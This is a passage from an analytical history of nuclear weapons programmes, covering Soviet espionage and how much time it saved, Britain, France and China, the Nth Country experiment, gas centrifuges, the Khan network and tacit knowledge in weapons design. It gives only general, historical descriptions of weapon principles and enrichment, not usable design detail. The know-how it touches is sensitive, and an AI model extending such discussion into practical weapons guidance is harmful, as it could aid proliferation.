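Ord says the most valuable leak, a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, came from Fuchs in October 1945. A similar delay probably explains that date. Fuchs, who had been at Los Alamos since August 1944, and his courier, Harry Gold, later told investigators that Fuchs had handed over a description of the plutonium bomb in Santa Fe in June 1945, the month before the first American test. The intelligence service sent Beria its written account of the design in October. On the June trip, Gold also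 collected material from David Greenglass, an army machinist who worked on the explosive part of the bomb, so Ord's date of September 1945 for Greenglass is probably late too. If the June date is right, the Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb for more than four years before it tested a copy.

The spies also reported on the plants for making fissile material. Fuchs and Hall described methods of separating uranium-235, and the engineer Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, the American separation site in Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235, enough to analyse but far too little for a bomb. George Koval, an American whom Soviet intelligence had recruited while he lived in the Soviet Union, became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge in 1944. He passed on details of one component of the implosion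 bomb, probably in 1945.

| When | What Moscow learned | Probable source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1941 | British scientists thought a uranium-235 bomb feasible | Cairncross, or possibly Maclean |
| Early 1942 | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Several spies |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium | Uncertain, possibly Fuchs |
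| October 1944 to March 1945 | Implosion could be used in a bomb | Hall, perhaps with others |
| February 1945 | The United States and Britain were trying to control the world's uranium | Probably Maclean |
| June to October 1945 | A detailed description of the implosion bomb | Fuchs, with details from Greenglass |

### A spy who did not exist and one who stayed hidden

Ord lists "Perseus" as an unknown physicist who supplied summaries of 237 secret American papers in the spring of 1943. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) says that "there was no Perseus". The name comes from memoirs that Soviet intelligence officers published in the early 1990s. In 1995 the American government released deciphered wartime Soviet cables, which showed that the spy in question was Hall. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive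 and had not been publicly exposed, and gave the imaginary spy characteristics that did not fit him. Ord took his entry from a history that Richard Rhodes published, also in 1995.

Removing Perseus from the list of spies changes the account of who spied more than the account of what Moscow knew. Kurchatov reviewed a collection of American research in July 1943, so somebody must have supplied it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also attributes data on plutonium to a spy whom historians have not identified.

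Klehr and Haynes also named another spy, Oscar Seborer, an army technician who had studied electrical engineering. He worked at Oak Ridge before moving to Los Alamos in December 1944. In 1951 he left the United States with his brother, and they eventually settled in Moscow under the name Smith. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) heard about his spying only in the mid-1950s, from an informant inside the American Communist Party. A communist lawyer who had acted as Seborer's go-between told the informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The FBI could not investigate openly without endangering its informant, and the story stayed in its files for decades.

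It is unclear what Seborer gave the Soviets. In 1947 Soviet intelligence headquarters wrote that a group of agents closely matching Seborer and his relatives had done hardly any work. But the Soviet government awarded him a medal in 1964, and Klehr and Haynes think he may have worked earlier for military intelligence, a separate service. After a newspaper suggested in 2020 that Seborer had known more than the other spies, Los Alamos National Laboratory checked its classified records and disagreed. He had worked on the bomb's firing circuits and probably knew them well, but he had only a limited view of the whole project. Fuchs had helped develop the implosion bomb and knew as much about it as anyone, so the discovery of Seborer gives little reason to change the estimates of time saved.

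### How Kurchatov used the documents

Kurchatov began reading intelligence documents in the autumn of 1942. On 27 November he sent an analysis to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, who supervised the project. Very few of Kurchatov's colleagues knew the documents existed. He would suggest an approach to a team without saying why he expected it to work. He also drew up questions for intelligence officers to pass to their agents. As the material grew, he needed help from specialists in metals, chemistry and isotope separation, and a few of them gained access. According to Shamberg, the government set up a bureau in September 1945, under a general in the secret police, to translate and process the documents.

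A team that did not know where an idea came from had to prove it through its own calculations and experiments. Even scientists who had seen the documents repeated the measurements, because Beria worried that the Americans might be planting false information. Kovalchuk and colleagues argue that the intelligence would have been useless without this work. They belong to the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory and have some reason to stress what its scientists did, but the point is sound. Kurchatov could use a stolen result to choose an experiment worth doing and spare his teams several that would have failed, but they still had to do the one that worked.

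The leaks of 1943 did not narrow Soviet research much. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than a hundred people, yet it worked on graphite, heavy-water and ordinary-water reactors, and on more than one way of separating uranium-235. Kurchatov could not yet be sure that the American choices were right, or that the Soviet Union could copy them.

After Hiroshima, Stalin could be much surer that an atomic bomb could be built. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he chose to imitate the American route as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable. Soviet designers copied the American implosion design for their first bomb. Two spies had supplied it separately, which made the design less likely to be an American trick. This mattered greatly to the project's leaders, who had reason to think that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed.

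The Soviets also had their own design. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, wrote after the Soviet Union collapsed that his team had already worked out a better bomb by the time of the 1949 test. That design, which the Soviets tested in 1951, weighed about half as much as the copy of the American bomb and was about twice as powerful. They tested the copy first because an American bomb of that type had already worked.

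### Estimates of the time saved

Ord reports that people often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. Richard Rhodes, in *Dark Sun* (1995), estimates two. His main reason is that the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about it from the Smyth Report in August 1945.

The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that spying saved two or three years. He points to the strength of prewar Soviet physics, which also enabled the scientists to understand what the spies sent. But he thinks the supply of uranium mattered most in determining when the Soviet Union got its bomb.

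Kovalchuk and colleagues give the lowest estimate of the time saved, about a year. They think the intelligence helped the scientists choose which lines of research to follow and avoid some mistakes.

People who took part in the project, or who write on behalf of its institutions, often have a stake in how much credit the spies get. Shamberg complains that some Russian publications of the 1990s presented spies as the fathers of the Soviet bomb and neglected the scientists and engineers. The scientists sometimes overstated their own case. Konstantin Petrzhak, who with Flerov had discovered that uranium can split spontaneously, later said Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942 if there had been no war. A. M. Petrosyants, another participant, claimed the Soviet army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years if Germany had not invaded. Shamberg calls this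 far from reality. Before the war, most Soviet specialists had thought any practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away, and the country had no uranium of its own.

None of the estimates includes a calculation of which steps in the project would have finished later without the spies, but the project's dates allow a rough one.

### The wait for uranium

When Kurchatov's laboratory opened in April 1943, he had 20 kilograms of uranium. Ord puts the country's whole supply at a couple of tonnes, and a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. In November 1942 the government had ordered uranium mining to begin in Tajikistan, with a target of 4 tonnes of uranium salts a year. At that rate the mine would have needed more than 12 years to supply one reactor. The Soviets asked the United States for a kilogram of pure uranium as part of its wartime aid. The Americans sent the uranium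 but deliberately made it impure.

In July 1943 Kurchatov told the government that the country should accumulate 100 tonnes of uranium in 1944 and 1945. The following spring he reported that his laboratory had finished its theoretical work and needed uranium to begin practical work. The government responded by ordering 500 kilograms of uranium metal for that year, about one per cent of what a graphite reactor needed. In September 1944, when he already had far more information than he could use, Kurchatov pleaded with Beria for more support. He had just spent a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence, which convinced him that foreign scientists had made enormous progress. He wrote that his own project was in a "completely unsatisfactory" state and that the supply of raw materials was among its worst problems.

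The uranium shortage eased because the Red Army reached Germany, where Soviet search teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in the spring of 1945. Kurchatov estimated that German uranium saved about a year, as much time as Kovalchuk and colleagues say all the espionage saved.

The Soviet project can be compared with the American one at three points. Each project built an experimental reactor that showed a chain reaction would work, built a much larger production reactor to make plutonium, and successfully tested a bomb.

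| Event | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experimental reactor starts | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 49 months |
| First production reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 | 45 months |
| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months |

The Soviet Union was 49 months behind the United States both when it started its first reactor and when it tested its first bomb. Each country took about 32 months to get from reactor to bomb, which is surprising because the Soviets had a description of the finished bomb throughout that period, while the Americans had to invent it. Soviet industry was much weaker, so the stolen design may have kept the Soviets from falling further behind. But the entire lag already existed in December 1946, and until then the main obstacle had been uranium.

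### Why 29 months of warning need not save 29 months

Spying let the Soviets start preparing for a plutonium reactor in March 1943, 29 months before the Smyth Report came out in August 1945. To see how much of that time they needed, suppose that the first reactor required enough uranium and enough preparation, and that the Soviets could work on both at once. They had enough uranium by December 1946. Preparation included research, reactor design and the production of pure graphite, and it could begin only when they knew that such a reactor was worth building.

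If they had learned this in August 1945, they would have had 16 months to prepare before the uranium was ready. The first reactor would have started late only if the preparation took longer than that:

delay in months = preparation time − 16, or zero if the preparation took 16 months or less

Nobody knows how long the preparation would have taken, so the table tries several values.

| Months of preparation needed | Preparation complete if begun in March 1943 | Preparation complete if begun in August 1945 | Months by which spying brought the reactor forward |
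| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | March 1944 | August 1946 | 0 |
| 16 | July 1944 | December 1946 | 0 |
| 24 | March 1945 | August 1947 | 8 |
| 28 | July 1945 | December 1947 | 12 |
| 36 | March 1946 | August 1948 | 20 |
| 45 | December 1946 | May 1949 | 29 |

The early warning saves the full 29 months only in the last row, where the preparation takes all the time from March 1943 to December 1946 and the project never has to wait for uranium. That is hard to reconcile with Kurchatov's reports, which show that he was already waiting for uranium in the spring of 1944, about a year after he learned of the plutonium route. The preparation would have had to take 40 months for the early warning to save two years, as Rhodes's estimate would require if plutonium were the only gain.

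Some evidence supports a figure that high. In July 1939 Fermi and Szilard thought of arranging uranium in layers or lumps within graphite, and the Americans took 41 months to get from there to a working reactor. For most of that time, though, they had a small budget and did not know whether a reactor would work. Soviet physicists starting in August 1945 would have had the Smyth Report to guide them and the full support of the state. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. A much larger staff could probably have done the same work in much less time after the war. Preparation would probably have taken from one to two and a half years, in which case learning about plutonium early saved between zero and 14 months.

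This calculation assumes that the uranium would have arrived on the same date without the spies, and it might not have. Soviet scientists knew without espionage that uranium mattered, and in July 1940 three academicians urged the government to build up a state reserve of it. But the government did little until intelligence reports helped persuade it that other countries were working on a bomb. Without those reports, there might have been no Soviet project in the spring of 1945, and perhaps no teams searching for uranium in Germany. Spying may also have made the search more urgent, because Moscow had learned in February that the United States and Britain were trying to control the world's supply.

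If the Soviets would have missed the German uranium without spying, then spying deserves some of the credit for the year that Kurchatov thought the uranium had saved. Spying could then plausibly have saved two years in total, though not for the reason Rhodes gives. The reports of 1941 and 1942, which convinced the government that a bomb was worth pursuing, would have saved more time than the technical information about plutonium.

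### When the design was needed

The Soviets could not use a finished bomb design until they had enough plutonium for a bomb. Their first production reactor started in June 1948, and making and extracting that plutonium took about another year. They therefore did not need a design until the middle of 1949, about four years after Fuchs supplied one in 1945.

Without the stolen design, Soviet designers would have had to discover for themselves that a plutonium bomb needs implosion, which the Smyth Report left out, and then make it work. Scientists at Los Alamos discovered in the summer of 1944 that the simpler method used for uranium would fail with plutonium, and they tested an implosion bomb about a year later. Soviet designers could have started in the middle of 1946, taken three times as long, and still finished before their plutonium was ready. In that case, the stolen design saved them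 effort and reduced the risk of failure but did not bring the test forward.

There are reasons to doubt that the Soviets would have finished their own design so soon. Ord thinks the Americans probably could not have built an implosion bomb in time without three particular experts, one of them the mathematician John von Neumann. The Soviets did not test their own design until September 1951, 25 months after they tested the copy. If that was the earliest they could have managed, copying the American bomb saved about two years. But the test date doesn't establish how long they would have needed without the American design. Work on the copy had taken up the designers' time, and they had little reason to hurry once it had worked, so they might otherwise have finished sooner. They had also learned from the American design and from testing it, and without that knowledge they might have taken longer.

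## How later nuclear powers reached the bomb, and what set their pace

After the Soviet Union, the next countries to test an atomic bomb were Britain, France and China. Britain did so seven years after the United States, France almost fifteen years after, and China nineteen years after. All five countries later tested fusion bombs, but in a different order.

| Country | First fission test | First fusion test | Years between |
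| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 (mostly fission) or November 1955 | 4.0 or 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

### Late starters

In both France and China, more than half of the lag behind the first American nuclear test passed before the government decided to build a bomb. The political scientist Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), dates each country's project from that decision, so the lag can be divided into the time before the decision and the time after it.

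| Country | Years from the first American test to the decision | Years from the decision to its own first test | Total lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| France | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| China | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Britain and France each took six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one. France tested eight years after Britain because it decided eight years later. Secrecy about the design can hardly explain why France decided later, since every government knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. At most, secrecy made the project look more expensive to a country that would have to redo the research.

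The decision dates are rough, and Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable. He starts the Soviet project in 1945, although Kurchatov's laboratory had opened two years earlier. France's atomic energy commission was running a reactor well before the government asked for a bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, though they had to rebuild much of that expertise at home. A short time from decision to test may therefore mean that a country had already done much of the work.

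### From fission to fusion

China tested a fusion bomb less than three years after its first fission test, while the United States took more than seven years. Work on a fusion bomb can begin before a fission test, however, so these intervals don't show how long the work took. Chinese physicists began studying fusion weapons in 1960, almost four years before their country's first fission test, and had worked on them for about six and a half years by the fusion test in June 1967. American physicists had discussed a fusion bomb during the war, but the government gave it little priority until President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. The United States tested its fusion bomb two years and nine months after that order, which is about as long as the interval between tests that the table gives for China.

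Soviet interest in fusion also began early. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, intelligence about American ideas for a fusion bomb started to reach Kurchatov in 1945. That October, a London newspaper reported a physicist's claim that it was possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets did not learn from their spies how to build a fusion bomb.

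The Soviet Union was 27 months behind the United States in fusion, measured by each country's first test in which fusion contributed at all, and 36 months behind measured by the first true fusion bombs. The United States tested a device that drew a small part of its energy from fusion in May 1951, and the Soviet Union tested its own mostly fission device in August 1953. Comparing that Soviet test with the first true American fusion bomb gives a lag of only nine months. The choice of definition changes the lag much less when the same definition applies to both countries.

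### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", the unknown next state to build a bomb. In the spring of 1964, a few months before China's first test, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a bomb without access to any secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, published the heavily censored reports on the project.

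The two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had only recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and get help with unclassified computing, but they had to avoid classified information. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that no one's expression could hint that they were on the right track. They still held security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would count as restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act.

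Livermore expected the work to take a year. The physicists finished their design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of effort. They could have finished much sooner by designing a Hiroshima-type uranium bomb, but they chose the harder plutonium bomb, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the design remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results.

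The State Department told its staff that the physicists had produced a workable design. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that anyone can know this from the released documents. In the surviving fragments of the Livermore review, the laboratory's calculations disagree with the physicists' figures, and the reviewers say that confidence in the predicted explosive power is unwarranted. The best evidence that the design was workable is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that the senior weapons designer James Frank had told him the bomb would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein finds this too vague to settle the matter. His hunch is that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most.

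Even if the design would have worked, the three physicists were unusually able. Frank said that all of them were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he did not think just any three physicists could have done the same. They could also draw on two decades of published research on explosives and reactors, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Their report lists possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in print, so some secrets may have reached them. They saw no way to design a credible fusion bomb without testing it.

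The experiment is still useful evidence about which steps set the pace of a bomb program. Two or three capable people needed less than three years to produce a design that professionals took seriously. The Soviet Union, which could draw on its whole economy, needed almost four years after Hiroshima to obtain enough plutonium for one bomb.

### The Progressive case

In 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, that tried to explain how a fusion bomb works. The American government went to court to stop the magazine from printing it. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources, and the government replied that the article contained restricted data. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine's editor told officials he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's limited background could have uncovered such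 an important secret.

MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes what followed. In March a federal judge barred publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator, listing published sources that already revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper printed his letter, and several more threatened to. The government then abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

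The government gave away information by going to court, much as it had by deleting a sentence from the Smyth Report. A reader of Morland's article could not have been sure he was right, but the lawsuit strongly suggested he was. People like Hansen also learned from it that there was something to look for.

The case is good evidence that outsiders could reconstruct the general idea of a fusion bomb, but weaker evidence that they could do so from a library alone, because Morland had also toured weapons plants and talked to people who worked in them. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* notes that none of the articles, including Morland's, gave precise details of how to design a weapon. Morland published 27 years after the first American fusion test, when five countries had already tested fusion bombs, so the date doesn't show how quickly a state could have found the idea.

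### The cost of fissile material

A country with a good bomb design still needs uranium-235 or plutonium. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing this fissile material the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. The accounts of the Manhattan Project that Ord sets out are consistent with this.

| Item | Share of cost |
| --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, mostly for separating uranium-235 | 60% |
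| Hanford, for making plutonium | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, for designing and building the bombs | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, twenty times as much as Los Alamos. The two largest separation plants at Oak Ridge took 26 and 24 per cent of the total. About two thirds of the project's spending went on construction.

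The Hiroshima bomb also had to wait for its nuclear material. The designers had everything except the uranium ready by May 1945, but Oak Ridge did not supply enough until July. For the plutonium bomb, the design and the material were ready closer together because the designers had so much trouble with implosion.

The Nth Country team's report also named plutonium as the main expense. It estimated that a small country would need about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, and about $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred. As in the Soviet project, design was unlikely to be the slowest step.

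### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge eventually made fissile material much easier to produce. It spins a gas containing uranium so fast that the heavier uranium-238 tends towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so a plant connects many of them in a network called a cascade.

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but dropped them because they kept breaking down. Ord reports that small Soviet and American teams made them work after the war with fairly minor changes, using existing engineering techniques. The improved centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other enrichment methods. The wartime teams missed the solution because they had committed too early to a poor basic design, not because anyone was keeping it secret from them.

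The solution, a simple and reliable centrifuge design, reached the United States from the Soviet Union through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped develop it there as a prisoner of war. After his release, he described it to American officials in 1957, and from 1958 he reproduced it at the University of Virginia. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work, then paid Union Carbide to find out how hard it would be for other countries to develop the technology. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every part and had a cascade of centrifuges running efficiently.

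Union Carbide also estimated how many years a country would need to produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges. In 1964 it gave separate figures for countries with and without some knowledge of American work, a rare contemporary estimate of how much time knowing a technical secret would save.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American know-how | 1964, with American know-how |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
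| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

On these figures, secrecy would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. It would stop a non-industrial country, though such a country would need foreign advisers and equipment even if it had the know-how. The estimates are shaky, because the 1964 figure for an industrial country without American know-how is three years longer than the 1960 figure, although the company had by then shown that the machines worked. Fifteen people who knew Zippe's design had mastered the machine in 15 months, so most of the time in every row must be for other work.

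The Commission wanted to keep the latest centrifuge technology secret, but West Germany was slightly ahead of the United States and its research was open. One American official thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the necessary skills. The United States considered asking the Germans and the Dutch to classify their work, but expected the Germans to be reluctant because sudden secrecy might make their neighbours suspect a weapons programme. Some of the information was already available. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that Iraqi scientists later used specifications from a 1960 report by Zippe.

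*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, says he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the design stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing improved. Tools that had been state of the art in the 1950s became commonplace, and by the 1980s manufacturing was no longer a barrier, so no leak was necessary. He still thinks export controls are useful against more advanced centrifuges and other ways of making fissile material.

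A country that has built a centrifuge is still far from having enough uranium for a bomb. Several countries on Kemp's list, including Italy and Sweden, stopped well short of a weapon, so their experience shows only how long it took them to build a centrifuge.

Pakistan built its bomb using stolen designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for URENCO, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. According to the Nuclear Museum, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister after India's first nuclear test in 1974 and went home in December 1975 with stolen centrifuge blueprints. By the mid-1980s, Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

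That was about ten years after the theft, even though Pakistan also bought parts from foreign suppliers. Union Carbide had estimated that an intermediate country with American know-how would need about seven years, and a non-industrial one with plenty of help about nine. Khan's blueprints therefore did not make Pakistan unusually fast. They probably saved time, perhaps the two years that Union Carbide estimated an intermediate country would save, but Kemp's evidence suggests that Pakistan could have built centrifuges without them.

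Khan later sold the technology to other countries, which had much less success with it. Iranian engineers lost many centrifuges before they learned why the machines were flying apart. Carrigan writes that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor. Libya bought everything Khan offered but never got it to work. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

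### Why later projects took longer

Hymans finds that later nuclear weapons projects took longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the bomb had been getting easier to build. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average.

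In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an essay adapted from the book, Hymans blames management. Building a bomb takes many skilled people who cooperate and report problems honestly, which they do best when their superiors respect their professional judgement. Most of the early projects belonged to states with competent bureaucracies, while many later ones belonged to states whose political leaders could bully or dismiss scientists at will.

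Iraq is his main example. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. He thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Kamel also made rival teams repeat each other's work and demanded sudden changes in technical direction. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

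Hymans finds other explanations for the slowdown inadequate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, some 20 years after the slowdown began. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the attack prompted Saddam to commit to a weapons project. Money doesn't explain the pattern either, because China succeeded after a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

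The Soviet project, whose leaders worked in fear of Stalin, looks like a counterexample. Hymans replies, following Holloway, that Soviet physicists kept a good deal of professional autonomy inside the police state. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because anyone who already knows that a project succeeded can usually find some autonomy in it.

The averages also rest on very few cases. The three later successes took 5 years (South Africa), 18 (Pakistan) and 29 (North Korea), so the average of 17 is close only to Pakistan's time. Pakistan's figure itself depends on which event ends the count, since it had the uranium after about 13 years but did not test a bomb until 1998, 26 years after it began. The averages also reflect a selection effect, because most of the strongest industrial states that wanted a bomb had built one by 1970, and others, such as West Germany and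 Japan, chose not to. The states that began later were weaker on average and would probably have been slower even with good managers.

Hymans also argued from his findings that Iran might take a very long time to build a bomb, or never succeed. When he wrote, Iran had taken 25 years to begin accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade, so bad management had not stopped its progress in enriching uranium.

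Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme. A state with the designs and machine tools can still fail at this. He named Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions.

South Africa, the quickest of the later successes, had trained scientists long before it decided to build a bomb. According to Carrigan, it sent them to American and European laboratories to learn peaceful nuclear technology. Five of its laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, and one of them later ran the country's atomic energy board. Carrigan finds that almost every successful nuclear state relied on its own scientists and sent some of them abroad to learn early in the programme.

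## Tacit knowledge and the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Nuclear states may have relied on their own scientists because building a bomb takes practical skill, or tacit knowledge, as well as a design. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, used this point to argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented.

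The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis explains that Polanyi had a political purpose, because he feared that governments would try to plan scientific research. If part of science was too personal for any state to possess, only working scientists could manage science.

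### The argument

The usual view is that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that explicit knowledge will persist, since decades of publication had made much of it impossible to withdraw. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), gives the full argument.

MacKenzie and Spinardi started from the premise that designing and making a nuclear weapon takes judgement that documents and computer programs do not contain. People acquire this judgement by doing the work, and they pass it on by working alongside beginners. Skills that nobody practises decay, and they disappear when the last people who have them die. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a country could not make the weapons just by following its old records. It would have to learn again by trial and error,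 and MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why that should be easier than learning the first time. They compared this relearning to that of archaeologists who have taught themselves to chip flint tools but cannot be sure that they are using the Stone Age technique.

The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that a country with a rival's drawings will be slow to copy the weapon if it lacks the rival's skills. The other is that a country that loses its own skills will lose the weapon too, even if it keeps the drawings. By 1995 several countries had tried to copy a bomb, but no country had lost its bomb-makers and tried to start again. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore had to infer the effects of such a loss mainly from the experience of the copiers.

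### Why Los Alamos grew to 3,000 people

The five lectures that the physicist Robert Serber gave to the first recruits at Los Alamos in April 1943 show that the basic idea of the bomb was already in place. Some physicists thought little remained to be done. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942 Oppenheimer had thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

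Much of the extra work was engineering. The physicists had assumed they could buy a suitable gun for the simpler bomb design from the army or navy, but they had to design and test most of it themselves. They had to learn how to shape plutonium, a metal nobody had worked with before, and how to cast explosives more precisely than any earlier use had required. Their first theoretical work on implosion was too formal to help much. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid dynamics, gave them most of the simple physical intuitions they needed.

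Taylor's contribution is a good example of tacit knowledge, but the size of the staff is weaker evidence of it. The worst setback at Los Alamos came in 1944, when plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples the physicists had studied earlier. They had lacked a fact that anyone could write down once it had been measured. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the physicists might mainly have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, though they thought the historical evidence was against this. Building the bomb took far more than textbook physics, but that doesn't show that most of the extra knowledge was impossible to write down.

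### What weapon designers said about judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, designers simulated explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code. After four decades of work, and with the world's fastest computers, they had a better chance than most engineers of turning their skill into explicit knowledge.

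Nuclear weapons designers said that their computer programs did not fully explain the physics. One estimated that the programs explained 95 per cent of it at best, and sometimes only half. Designers adjusted the programs to fit the results of past tests, and considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosive power came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on experience to decide when to trust a program. One designer had tried to put this experience into a classified textbook, but found the subject "too dynamic".

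A new weapon designer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Senior designers taught the younger ones and reviewed their proposals. One person estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. Factories also needed designers to judge whether the small nicks and scratches that parts often picked up mattered. Designers at Livermore made 150 to 200 of these judgements a month for each type of weapon.

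Some of these people were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to say that computers could not replace testing. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, later wrote that disagreements about the content and importance of such knowledge parallel people's interests. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

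The interviews are a less reliable guide to a country's first bomb. All but the oldest designers had worked on compact, advanced weapons, in which a small change can determine whether the weapon works. One designer said much of the physics of nuclear weapons is "quite forgiving". It is less clear how much judgement a designer needs for a large, simple bomb.

### The British bomb

Britain's project is a better test of how far tacit knowledge slows copying, because Britain started with more information than any other country that followed the United States. In 1940 two refugee physicists in England, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum that helped show that a bomb was feasible. More than twenty scientists from the British mission later worked at Los Alamos, and some, including Peierls, Taylor and Fuchs, had central roles.

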